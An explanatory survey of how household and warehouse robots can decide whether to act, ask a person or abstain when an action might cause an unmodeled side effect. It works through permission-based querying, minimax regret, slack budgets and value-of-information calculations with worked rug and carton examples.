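# When a household or warehouse robot should stop and ask about a possible side effect

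## What the choice between acting, asking and abstaining involves

People give household and warehouse robots short instructions, such as "mop the kitchen" or "fetch the part from bin 14", that leave out almost all the side effects they would mind. A robot following them may mark a floor, or move or break somebody's things. Sometimes there is a sign of this beforehand, such as a low confidence score, a warning in the text that a language model produces while planning, or an object that nobody has marked as safe to move. The robot can then act, ask or abstain. Acting means carrying out the planned movement without consulting anyone. Asking means putting a question to a person and waiting for the answer. Abstaining means leaving the doubtful movement undone, by refusing, stopping or taking another route.

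A home robot that has just mopped the kitchen may have to return to its charger in the hall. The quickest route crosses a pale rug, the robot's wheels are wet, and nobody has mentioned the rug. A warehouse robot may have to pick a part from a bin that is behind an unlabelled carton. It could reach the bin by pushing the carton aside.

Acting is fine if the family wipes its boots on the rug anyway and the carton holds packing paper. If the rug is wool and the carton holds glassware, the robot has done damage that one question might have prevented. Asking can also go wrong. The owner may be asleep, and waiting for an answer can have side effects too, because water drips from the robot's wheels onto the floorboards. The warehouse worker has to walk over and look inside the carton, and after the tenth call he or she may well say yes without looking.

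Abstaining often has its own risks. The detour around the rug may carry dirty water over a longer stretch of wooden floor, and leaving the part in its bin holds up an order. In 2018, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not fly off, because the developers had programmed the cars not to run into obstacles. According to a public repository of such incidents hosted by Oregon State University, the cars were stuck until the driver took control. The developers later programmed them to edge forward and startle the birds.

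### Side effects and what they are not

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, define negative side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects of an agent's actions" that occur on top of the intended ones. An agent is any system that chooses its own actions, such as a robot. Whether an effect is undesired depends on the person, so the same damp track can be a side effect in one household but not in another. "Unmodeled" means that the agent's model, its internal description of the task and the surroundings, does not represent the harm. Their example resembles the case of the wet wheels. A robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as it can dirties a rug on the way, because its designers modeled how long pushing takes but not its effect on the rug.

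Under a strict reading of the definition, a robot with no representation of a harm would seem to have no reason to hesitate. Part of the answer is that the robot's model may be missing very little. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the robot's description of its situation includes the type of surface under it, so it can detect the rug, but nothing in its model counts dirt on the rug as a loss. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 overview by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, had already drawn this distinction with the example of a scratched wall, which a robot may observe without recognising that anyone minds. A useful doubt therefore has to come from outside the task model, for example from a list of objects whose owner has not said whether they may change, or from a language model whose training data includes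 a lot of text about carpets.

Side effects are easy to confuse with three other problems that can make a robot stop: ambiguous instructions, infeasible tasks and harmful orders. If the owner says "bring me the cup" and there are two cups, the robot cannot tell which one to bring. The robot at the edge of the rug has a clear task. If the bin sits higher than the arm can reach, the task is infeasible, and the result shows it because the job does not get done. Most research on side effects concerns harm that designers easily miss because the job still gets done. If someone orders a robot to pour bleach into a neighbour's fish tank, asking that person for confirmation would achieve nothing, because the harm is what they asked for. The owner of the rug never chose the stain and would probably object to it if asked.

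These distinctions matter for judging any method of asking, because a robot can measure very well how uncertain it is about which cup the owner means and still register no uncertainty about the rug. The categories sometimes overlap. If the warehouse robot may not push the carton and has no other way to the bin, doubt about a side effect has made the task infeasible. Saisubramanian and colleagues also exclude breakdowns and deliberate attacks, so a leaking motor would not count as a side effect.

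### Why nobody can write the full list

Designers tell robots beforehand to avoid the dangers they foresee, but they cannot list every danger, and the 2021 overview gives several reasons. Two are old problems in artificial intelligence. Nobody can write down every condition an action needs to go as planned (the qualification problem), or every indirect consequence it may have (the ramification problem). Testing in a simulator does not reveal everything designers missed, because the people who build simulators also leave things out. Companies then sell the same machine into homes that differ from the ones where they tested it. Finally, much of what counts as harm is a matter of taste, which varies between people and cultures.

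Robot vacuum cleaners illustrate this with a very simple task. In 2016, one ran over animal faeces in a Florida house and kept cleaning, smearing the mess through the home. The repository at Oregon State University records that it completed its assigned cycle, so by the machine's built-in measure nothing had gone wrong. The entry lists a second such incident in 2019. In South Korea in 2015, a vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and the fire department had to free her. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. A design team whose members all sleep in beds would have had little reason to think of it.

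### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most of the methods for deciding when to ask use the vocabulary of planning. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, whether its wheels are wet, what surface lies under them. An *action* is something that the robot can do in a state, such as rolling forward one step. The action leads to a new state, often with some uncertainty, and the *transition function* T gives the probability of each possible result. A *reward* is a number that scores an action in a state; costs are negative rewards. A *policy* is a rule that says what the robot does in each situation. Researchers call the whole package a Markov decision process, and planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Written out, the value V of following a policy π from a state s is

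V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′)

The value is the reward R for the next action plus the average value of the states s′ that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. The factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that each step scores −1 for the home robot, that the route over the rug takes 10 steps and the route around it 16, and ignore γ. The robot's model accounts only for time, so it compares −10 with −16 and crosses the rug. Now add a penalty for the stain. In their experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues used 10 for a severe side effect and 5 for a mild one. A penalty of 10 lowers the rug route's score to −20, so the robot goes around. A penalty of 5 lowers it only to −15, so the robot still crosses. The robot's model does not include this penalty, and asking the owner is one way to get it.

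Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the task first instead of adding the two quantities together, because time and the cost of cleaning a rug come in different units. They then give the robot a *slack*, the amount of task reward it may give up to reduce side effects. The least slack that avoids the stain altogether is the difference between the best plan overall and the best plan that never touches the rug, which here is 6 steps. The user decides whether avoiding the stain is worth 6 extra steps. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that the user might prefer some dirt if the detour took ten times as long as the direct route.

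### Avoidable and irreversible harm

A side effect is *avoidable*, in the 2022 definition, if some policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it, and *unavoidable* otherwise. The stain on the rug is avoidable if the robot can go around the rug. Moving the carton is unavoidable if it blocks the only path to the bin, because the robot must then move it or leave the order unfilled, no matter how much slack it has. A person can also change the surroundings, which the robot cannot do. Rolling up the rug before the mopping starts, or clearing the cartons from in front of the bins, removes the side effect without the robot having to learn anything about it.

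Reversibility is a separate property. Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect reversible if the robot or someone else can undo it. A broken vase is irreversible, but marks on a wall are reversible, even though a person may have to repaint it. Clean water spilled on a rug dries, but dirty water may permanently stain pale wool. The robot can slide the carton back unless it had glass inside and has fallen off the shelf. As the missing label suggests, a robot may not know in advance whether the effects of its next action can be undone.

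The same degree of doubt matters more when an action could cause irreversible harm. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that crossing the rug leaves a mark that the owner minds. If cleaning off the mark is as bad as taking 10 extra steps, the expected loss is 0.5 steps, well below the 6 extra steps a detour takes. If the mark is permanent and as bad as 400 extra steps, the expected loss is 20, and the robot should go around or ask. The owner's complaint after a mistake can also tell the robot what it would have learned by asking, but the robot can then put things right only if the damage is reversible. If the damage is permanent, the complaint may still help the robot avoid damaging another rug.

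Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, count irreversibility among five physical constraints that set robots apart from AI agents that operate a computer. They also reviewed 64 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and found that only 5 explicitly assess whether a system anticipates the effects of its actions, and 3 assess whether it checks the outcome afterwards. Most of the rest concentrate on carrying out the action, so a robot could do well on them while damaging things around it.

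### Robots in homes and warehouses in late 2026

Robots are further along in warehouses than in homes. The research organisation Epoch AI found that robots already transport goods in warehouses commercially, while most industrial and household tasks have not reached that stage. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes warehouse machines that sort small items and shift pallets, but still classes the humanoids meant for tidying homes as prototypes. Newer machines more closely resemble the robot with the carton. In June 2026 the startup Robot.com launched a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes (Popa, 2026, *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*).

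The best public evidence on unaided housework comes from the company Figure, which rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots that had never been there. The robots tidied toys, made beds and folded towels without remote control, and succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56 per cent), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the toy task, and that any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. None of the criteria in that account covers whether the robot disturbed anything else in the room.

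In the home robot services that people can buy, a remote person often steers the robot. 1X's humanoid Neo is due in American homes at the end of 2026, and Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that operators will control it at first. Fortune (2025) reported that a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over the robot's body and cameras for complicated chores such as vacuuming. Tau Robotics in San Francisco sells cleanings by robots that human pilots steer remotely, though a co-founder says the machines can already vacuum and mop alone. When a reporter from *MIT Technology Review* tried the service, the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A human pilot therefore does not eliminate side effects, and may know no more about the household's rugs than the software does.

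As robots take over more control from people, they make more of these decisions, and small error rates add up. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. At that rate of movement, a robot that stopped to ask before one movement in a hundred would interrupt somebody 100 times a day.

### Four views and three disputes

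There are four competing views on how a robot should choose. The most cautious is that it should ask before changing anything it does not already have permission to change. The second is that it should ask only when the answer is likely to improve the outcome enough to outweigh the disruption of asking. The third, a statistical approach, is that it should ask just often enough to guarantee that its error rate stays below a chosen level. The fourth is that it should act and learn from the times when people stop or correct it.

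Much of the disagreement is about three points. The first is whether a robot is uncertain when there is a real risk of harm. A rule about when to ask helps little if the robot hesitates over harmless steps but is confident about driving over a rug. The second is how much time and patience the robot's questions take from the people around it, and how much damage to their belongings results when it doesn't ask. The third is whether an owner, a colleague on the warehouse floor or a remote operator is available to answer, and what the robot should do when nobody is.

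## The view that a robot should ask before changing anything not already permitted

On the most cautious of the four views, a robot needs permission for every change it makes. The home robot's owner has never mentioned the rug, so the robot keeps its wet wheels off it until the owner says dirt there does not matter. Nobody has told the warehouse robot it may move the carton, so it leaves the carton where it is. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) turned this rule into a planning method in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*.

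The rule's main attraction is that it works even when the robot fails to recognise danger. A robot with no information about wool and stains can still predict that the rug will go from clean to dirty, and nobody has permitted that change, so it would ask. A robot that asked only when its confidence was low might drive across the rug without asking.

Under this rule, the robot also does not treat silence as consent. Zhang and colleagues point out that users often lack the time, patience or foresight to mention everything, and may wrongly assume that a robot has common sense about cats and vases. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, add that people leave out outcomes they think are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. The rule protects by default any object that everybody forgot. Computer security engineers have long preferred the same default because people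 will overlook something in a large system.

The obvious drawback is the number of questions, since a home contains thousands of things that a robot has no explicit permission to change. Zhang and colleagues reject asking about all of them as "unbearably tedious" for the user, and most of their paper is about how a robot can follow the rule while asking few questions.

### Free, locked and unknown features

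The method describes the world as a list of *features*, such as the robot's location, the cleanliness of the rug or the position of the carton. A feature is *free* if the robot has been told it may change that feature, *locked* if it has been told it may not, and *unknown* otherwise. For the user, every feature is either free or locked, although the user may never have thought about most of them. The method assumes that the features the robot lists as free or locked are classified correctly.

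Until the user says otherwise, the robot treats unknown features as locked. The best plan available under that restriction is the *safely-optimal policy*: the policy with the highest expected reward among those that never reach a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Zhang and colleagues compute it with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less, as in the value formula above. The program maximises

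Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to

x(s, a) = 0 for every action a in every state s where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

Another constraint keeps the counts consistent, so that the robot leaves a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there:

Σ x(s′, a′) = [s′ = s₀] + γ · Σ x(s, a) · T(s, a, s′)

Here s₀ is the starting state, and the square bracket equals 1 if s′ is that state and 0 if it is not.

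The restriction is absolute, so the home robot goes around the rug even if the detour adds 1,000 steps instead of 6. It can shorten the trip only by asking.

### Which features are worth a question

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The robot can instead enter an area with boxes through the open door d1 and leave through the closed door d2. On the way, it can push aside box b1 or b2, or take longer and go around all the boxes. There is also a third box, b3, and a closed outside door, d3. The robot has no information about whether the user minds a dirty carpet, a moved box or an opened door.

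Before asking anything, the robot plans for different possible answers. It first assumes it may change every unknown feature, finds the best plan, and notes which unknown features that plan changes. It then assumes it may not change some of those features, plans again, and repeats this until no new features turn up.

| Features treated as locked | Best plan | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
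| None | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move b1, open d2 | b1, d2 |
| Carpet, b1 | Move b2, open d2 | b2, d2 |
| Carpet, d2 | No plan reaches the switch | None |
| Carpet, b1, b2 | Walk around the boxes, open d2 | d2 |

Box b3 and door d3 never appear in the last column, so no best plan moves b3 or opens d3, whatever the user says about the other features. Permission to do either would be useless, and the robot never asks for it. Zhang and colleagues call the remaining four features *relevant*. Four features can be locked or free in 16 combinations, but the robot has to plan for only the five in the table. If the carpet is free, for example, crossing it is best regardless of what else is locked. But in the worst case, the amount of planning doubles with each additional relevant feature.

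In both plans in the table where the robot moves a box, it then opens door d2, so permission to move a box is useless if the user forbids opening d2. A box is therefore worth asking about only if the robot may open d2. Suppose the robot asks about the carpet and d2, and the user permits only the door. The robot can reach the switch safely by walking around the boxes, but that is the slowest of the four routes, so asking about a box might still save time.

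### Choosing the question with the smallest worst-case regret

In the main version of the method, the robot may ask the user only one question, about at most k features. Slides by Zhang and colleagues give an example with k = 2, in which the robot asks whether it may move Box 1 or Box 2 and the user permits only Box 1. If there are more than k relevant features, the robot has to choose which to ask about without an estimate of how likely the user is to say yes.

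It does this by comparing each question with the best alternative. Let u(q, C) be the value of the robot's best safe plan after it asks question q, if C is the set of features that the user really would allow it to change. The *maximum regret* of q is the most that the robot could lose by asking q instead of some other question q′:

MR(q) = max over q′ and C of [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)]

The robot asks the question for which this number is smallest, the *minimax-regret* question.

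The slides compare two questions with worst-case regrets of 10 and 1, and a small layout with three carpets reproduces these figures. The best route crosses carpets 1 and 2 and has no penalty. Going around carpet 2 adds a penalty of 1, a separate route over carpet 3 has a penalty of 10, and a route that touches no carpet has a penalty of 20. If the robot asks about carpets 1 and 2, which lie on the best route, the user might forbid both but not mind dirt on carpet 3. The robot would then incur a penalty of 20, when asking about carpet 3 would have reduced it to 10, so the regret is 10. If it asks about carpets 1 and 3 instead, the worst outcome is that it goes around carpet 2 when the user would have let it cross, for a regret of 1.

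A robot that is new to a building has little basis for guessing how people would answer its questions, so planning for the worst case makes sense. But this gives very unlikely answers as much weight as likely ones. If almost every owner of a pale wool rug would forbid wet wheels on it, asking about the rug is probably unnecessary, but the regret formula doesn't include that probability. Methods that weigh probabilities against the disruption of asking are meant to address this problem.

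### How well the questions worked in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6×6 grid, with the robot in one corner and a switch in the opposite one. In each of 1,500 trials, they placed 10 clean carpets at random but kept two edges of the grid clear to guarantee one safe route. The robot received a random penalty between 0 and 1 for entering a bare cell and none for entering a carpeted one, so it generally gained by walking on carpet. It could ask one question before it moved.

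They compared their algorithm with an exhaustive search, random questions, no question, and a greedy method that builds a question by repeatedly adding whatever most reduces the worst-case regret. They scored each method from 0 for the best possible question to 1 for a useless one. Their algorithm matched the exhaustive search every time and took far less computation. They had already proved that it finds the minimax-regret question, so the gap between it and the other three methods is more informative than its perfect score.

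For small questions, the greedy method did about as well. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, almost any method found a good question. The advantage was greatest between these extremes. When the number of relevant carpets was varied, the advantage peaked where the robot had to choose 4 out of 10, which allows 210 different questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring by average regret, with a fixed probability that the user would permit each change. When permission was very unlikely, asking seldom helped and the choice of question hardly mattered. When permission was almost certain, the greedy method again did about as well.

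These results show that a robot can choose its question well in a small world with a complete map. No people took part, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would find the questions reasonable or answer them correctly.

One variation is closer to real homes and warehouses, where a person often does not mind a change as long as the robot undoes it, for example by closing a door behind it or putting a carton back. Zhang and colleagues call such features *revertible*. In this variation, the greedy method used both parts of its question on door d2, asking whether it was locked and whether it was revertible. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm asked about d2 and the carpet. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open is worth much less than permission to cross the carpet.

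### When the robot starts without a safe plan

The 2018 method chooses its question to improve on a safe plan that the robot already has, but the home robot may not have one. If the owner has said nothing about the wooden floor either, the robot has no permitted route to the charger, because the detour would wet the floorboards. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with this case. Its robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It tries to ask as few questions as possible, which requires an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change.

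Their worked example translates easily to the warehouse. Suppose that every way to the bin leads through a closed gate and then past either the carton or a stack of trays, one of which the robot has to push aside. The chance that opening the gate is allowed is 0.5, and the chance is 0.6 for moving the carton and the same for the trays. A natural strategy is to pick the plan most likely to be safe and ask about its most promising feature, which would be the carton. On average, this takes 2.24 questions. Asking about the gate first takes

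0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

questions, because a "no" about the gate settles the matter immediately.

To find such questions, the robot keeps two lists. The first contains the features that each possible plan would change. Here one plan changes the gate and the carton, and the other changes the gate and the trays. Once every plan includes a locked feature, no safe plan exists. The second list contains the smallest groups of features that would block every plan if they were all locked, which here are the gate alone and the carton together with the trays. Once every group includes a free feature, a safe plan exists. The robot scores each question by the share of a list that its answer is expected to settle. The gate scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the carton scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the gate.

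This score can mislead when a safe plan is unlikely. If the chance of permission is 0.9 for the gate and 0.1 for each of the other two, the robot still asks about the gate first and needs 2.71 questions on average. With a more elaborate score, which also estimates whether a safe plan exists at all, it asks about the carton or the trays first and needs 2.09. In simulated 6×6 grids with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, both scores led to almost as few questions as the optimum. Computing that optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than computing either score. In a 10×10 grid with 40 carpets, the more elaborate score came closest to the ideal.

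### Robots that treat "movable" as permission

In the 2018 and 2020 experiments, the researchers gave the robot its list of features. Robots can now build much of such a list themselves, using object detectors and vision-language models. Several navigation systems published since late 2025 use these tools to separate obstacles a robot may push from those it must avoid. This resembles the division into free and locked features, except that the systems use a physical criterion rather than permission.

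*HERO* (2025) comes closest to the permission rule. It prompts a vision-language model to say whether an object blocks the robot's path and would move if pushed, and to answer no if uncertain. The robot in *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models* (2026) touches only obstacles it has recognised as movable or passable. In one test it brushed against a small box on the way to its goal.

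Xi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Path-Creative Navigation*, chose nearly the opposite default for cartons. Their software classes anything detected as a box, carton, cube or chair as movable. If such an object blocks the way and there is too little room to pass on either side, their humanoid pushes it. They argue that treating every obstacle as fixed may leave a route blocked that the robot could have cleared. The robot asks pedestrians to step aside in narrow passages, but it has no step for asking who owns a carton.

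*HINT-VLM* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with the probability that a push will succeed, and refines it using the results of the robot's own pushes. A light carton of wine glasses could score very high, so a robot that followed the permission rule would need to record separately whether anyone minds the object being pushed.

Software agents also have a less strict default. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. This leaves the agent to judge which unmentioned changes matter, which the permission rule was meant to avoid.

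### Features missing from the robot's list

The permission rule protects only what the robot represents. If its description of the kitchen has no entry for the state of the rug, the robot doesn't treat the rug as an unknown feature and can drive across it without breaking any constraint. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has a complete model of its surroundings and is uncertain only about what the user permits.

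Detectors and language models can list many more features than a programmer could by hand, but each extra entry can mean more planning and more questions. Somebody may care, for instance, whether a door is shut, ajar or wide open. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that are sure to have the same status, so that one answer covers all the boxes, for example. They also point out that a robot can take shortcuts in choosing its questions without risking damage, because it still carries out only plans it has permission for. A bad shortcut leads to a less useful question or a longer detour.

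In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a language model to shorten the list of features a robot might ask about. Their robot learns from demonstrations in which a person guides it through a task. If the person keeps a cup upright every time but passes a laptop at very different distances, the robot cannot tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was just concentrating on the cup. The language model removes features that people are unlikely to care about, and the robot tells the person which of the remaining ones it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop.

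In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved what the robot learned by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while demonstrations given without guidance made it worse by 0.018. The effect is small. The researchers also made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study supports asking about features by name but does not test whether a robot can find the right one to ask about. The method also needs a list of candidate features to start from.

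Other researchers let people add missing features to the robot's list. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person might tell the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop. A language model then adds the laptop to the robot's features, extends the entry to other electronics, and removes features that no longer matter. All three steps were necessary. In tests that required extending an existing feature, a method that could only add new features scored 0.59 out of 1. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier technique in which a person teaches a new feature by guiding the robot's arm away from the laptop a few times. These methods repair the list only after somebody notices a mistake, so they do not prevent the first accident.

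### Wrong answers

Both of Zhang and colleagues' methods treat every answer as correct and final. A mistaken "yes" is the more serious error because it removes the protection completely, whereas a mistaken "no" only makes the robot take a detour.

People may say yes without thinking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners' responses to permission requests from AI agents range from careful review to blanket approval, depending partly on how often they have seen similar requests. They do notice some warning signs, and 69.2 per cent said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files. A warehouse worker might likewise look twice at a request to move a carton marked "fragile", but the carton in the example has no label.

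A careful answer can also be wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a supervisor who mixes up two switches, one safe and one unsafe, so any instruction that seems right to the supervisor produces the wrong result. An owner who tells the robot it can cross the rug may not realise that the robot's wheels are wet.

The permission rule partly solves this problem because the robot asks about conditions that may change, such as the cleanliness of the rug. Asking whether it may leave dirty water on the rug tells the owner what matters, unlike asking whether it may cross. People are also more likely to consider each question properly if the robot asks only about relevant features. Neither measure helps if the worker doesn't know what is in the carton and says yes anyway.

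### Stopping, and the alternative of a slack

When the 2020 method proves that no safe plan exists, the robot stops and tells the person that it cannot reach the goal safely. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that this does not suit tasks where the robot should finish the job while minimizing unavoidable side effects. Defenders of the rule can reply that stopping returns the decision to the person, who may lift a restriction or move the carton. This reply is good for the warehouse if the order can wait, but weaker for the kitchen, where the robot drips on the floorboards while it stands still. In Zhang and colleagues' model, asking takes no time, so damage caused by waiting is not counted.

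Saisubramanian and colleagues allow side effects but have the robot try to avoid them, even if it loses some task reward. The most it may lose is called the slack. The robot first collects feedback about which actions people mind. It then trains a model to predict the penalty in situations the feedback did not cover. Finally, it looks for the plan with the lowest predicted penalty among those that stay within the slack.

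Suppose that the warehouse robot has three ways to reach the bin, with the same penalties as for stains on the rug.

| Route | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Push the carton aside | 40 seconds | 10 |
| Nudge a parked trolley | 46 seconds | 5 |
| Go through the next aisle | 60 seconds | 0 |

Avoiding all side effects takes 20 seconds of slack, which is half the time of the direct route. In the experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the slack needed was typically within 15 per cent of the task's expected cost. If the warehouse manager allows only 15 per cent, the robot has 6 extra seconds, which is too little to avoid nudging the trolley.

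Suppose a delivery blocks the next aisle. The robot then can't avoid every side effect, however much slack it has, but with 6 seconds of slack it still nudges the trolley and fetches the part. Under the permission rule, the robot would ask about the carton or the trolley, and stop if the answer to both was no.

A robot given slack, the share of its task reward it may give up to avoid side effects, will use all of it even for a small benefit. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that gives up 50 per cent of its task reward to eliminate side effects, when giving up 25 per cent would have left a penalty of only 3. They note that many users would not want that trade. The user therefore has to choose a sensible limit, which may be harder than saying whether a carton can be moved.

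The larger difficulty is learning the penalties. Before the robot gets any feedback, its model contains no side effects, so it assumes every change is permitted, which is the reverse of the permission rule. In simulated 15×15 grids, 500 queries about randomly chosen actions reduced side effects considerably. Few households would answer that many questions about a robot's movements, whereas the 2018 method asks one question about a handful of named objects. Correcting the robot as it worked took less feedback, but somebody had to watch it constantly. The slack method also depends on which features the robot uses to describe its situation. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed surface type from those features, the robot could no longer learn properly which floors to avoid.

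Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, reduce the burden on the person by having the robot choose which situations to ask about and what form the question takes, such as a request for approval or for a demonstration. The robot considers the person's effort when making these choices. It also starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects, and relies on accurate answers.

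The two approaches suit different kinds of harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit theirs to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and a slack makes sense for damp floorboards or a trolley that ends up slightly out of place. Asking first is the better default for a carton that may contain glassware. A robot could use both by locking anything it might permanently damage and applying a slack to the rest.

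## The view that a robot should ask when the answer is worth the interruption

The permission rule doesn't account for how likely the owner is to object or how much trouble a question causes. Supporters of a second view think the robot should use both to estimate the expected loss from acting, abstaining and asking, then choose the option with the smallest loss.

### The sum for the rug

Suppose that the only way to the charger is over the rug. Let p be the probability that crossing with wet wheels leaves a mark that the owner minds, and H the harm that such a mark does. V is the value of reaching the charger, which the robot loses if it stays where it is, and C is the cost of putting a question to the owner. If the owner always answers correctly, the expected losses are

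- acting: pH
- abstaining: V
- asking: C + pV

The robot pays for the question in any case. With probability p the owner objects, and then the robot also gives up the trip. Asking is better than acting if C + pV is less than pH, and better than abstaining if C + pV is less than V. The robot should therefore ask when

C/(H − V) < p < 1 − C/V

Below this range, a mark is so unlikely that the robot should cross the rug without asking. Above it, the owner is so likely to object that the robot should stay off the rug, again without asking.

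If, as before, the trip is worth 10 steps, the harm is a loss of 100 and a question is a loss of 1, the robot should ask when the probability of harm, p, is between 1/90 (about 1.1 per cent) and 90 per cent. If a question is a loss of 3 steps, the range narrows to between 3.3 and 70 per cent. At a loss of 9, both limits equal 10 per cent, and asking is no longer the best choice at any probability.

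That 10 per cent is V/H, the point where a robot with nobody to ask would switch from crossing to staying put. An answer helps most at that point. Without one, the robot expects to lose 10 whether it crosses or stays put. With a free answer it expects to lose only 1, so the answer is worth at most 9.

If the robot can take the detour from the earlier example, abstaining adds only 6 steps, so V is 6 and a question isn't worth asking if the interruption counts as a loss of more than 5.64. Questions are also less useful when the harm is easy to fix. If the mark wipes off and H is only 5, crossing is a smaller loss than giving up the trip even when the owner minds, so by this reckoning no answer would change what the robot does.

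### When the person may be wrong

Now suppose that the owner sometimes makes a mistake. When crossing would leave a mark, there is a 5 per cent chance that the owner says "fine" anyway, and the robot crosses. With the same harm and trip value, the expected loss from asking becomes

C + p(0.95V + 0.05H) = C + 14.5p

| Cost of a question | Ask if answers are always right | Ask if 5% of harmful crossings get a "fine" |
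|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% to 90% | 1.2% to 62% |
| 3 | 3.3% to 70% | 3.5% to 48% |
| 9 | Never | Never |

The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit falls a lot, because a mistaken "fine" matters most where harm is likely. If p is above 69 per cent, even a question that inconveniences no one is pointless, because after hearing "fine" the robot should still estimate the chance of a mark at more than 10 per cent, and at that level it should stay off the rug.

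The carton is a harder case, since the worker may say yes without looking inside. If the worker looks only half the time and otherwise says yes, they will approve half of all harmful pushes. With the same figures and a loss of 1 for asking, the robot should ask only if the chance of damage is between 2.2 and 16 per cent. If the worker never looks and always says yes, the robot gains nothing by asking, however small the interruption.

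### Value of information

An answer's *value of information* is how much it can be expected to reduce the robot's loss, leaving aside the burden of the question. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, trace the idea to a 1966 article by the decision theorist Ronald Howard. For the rug, this value is p(H − V) when p is below 10 per cent and (1 − p)V when p is above that. The robot should ask if the value is greater than C.

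The value of information depends on how much a wrong choice would matter, as well as on how uncertain the robot is. The robot may have no idea whether its owner would like it to park facing left or right, but the answer is worth almost nothing. It may also be 98 per cent sure that driving over a rug will do no harm, and still have good reason to ask. If damage to the rug counts as a loss of 100, the remaining 2 per cent is an expected loss of 2, which is more than the loss of 1 from interrupting the owner. A robot that asked only when its uncertainty was high would ask about parking but not about the rug.

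*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant called REVOIR that uses this distinction. A language model proposes several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. For a possible question, the assistant simulates the answer each imagined user would give and scores what it would do next. It asks only if the expected score, minus a penalty for making the user read and answer, is higher than the score for acting straight away. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a similar agent that repeats the calculation after each answer. It picks the question with the highest net value and stops asking when no question's net value is positive.

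In a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. The test shows that well-chosen questions lead to better plans, but because a language model played the user, it doesn't show how real people would react to the questions.

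Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a question-answering task in which users could correct wrong answers. REVOIR often calculated that asking would gain nothing over answering at once and waiting for the correction. The same reasoning would suit a robot whose mistakes can be reversed, such as putting plates on the wrong shelf.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) had already applied expected-value reasoning to software that shares control with its user. Its test system, LookOut, read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment. The expected value of each option changes linearly with that probability, so the best option changes at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.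 In the rug example the probability is of harm, so the order is reversed, and the robot should act when the probability is low and hold off when it is high, but still ask in between.

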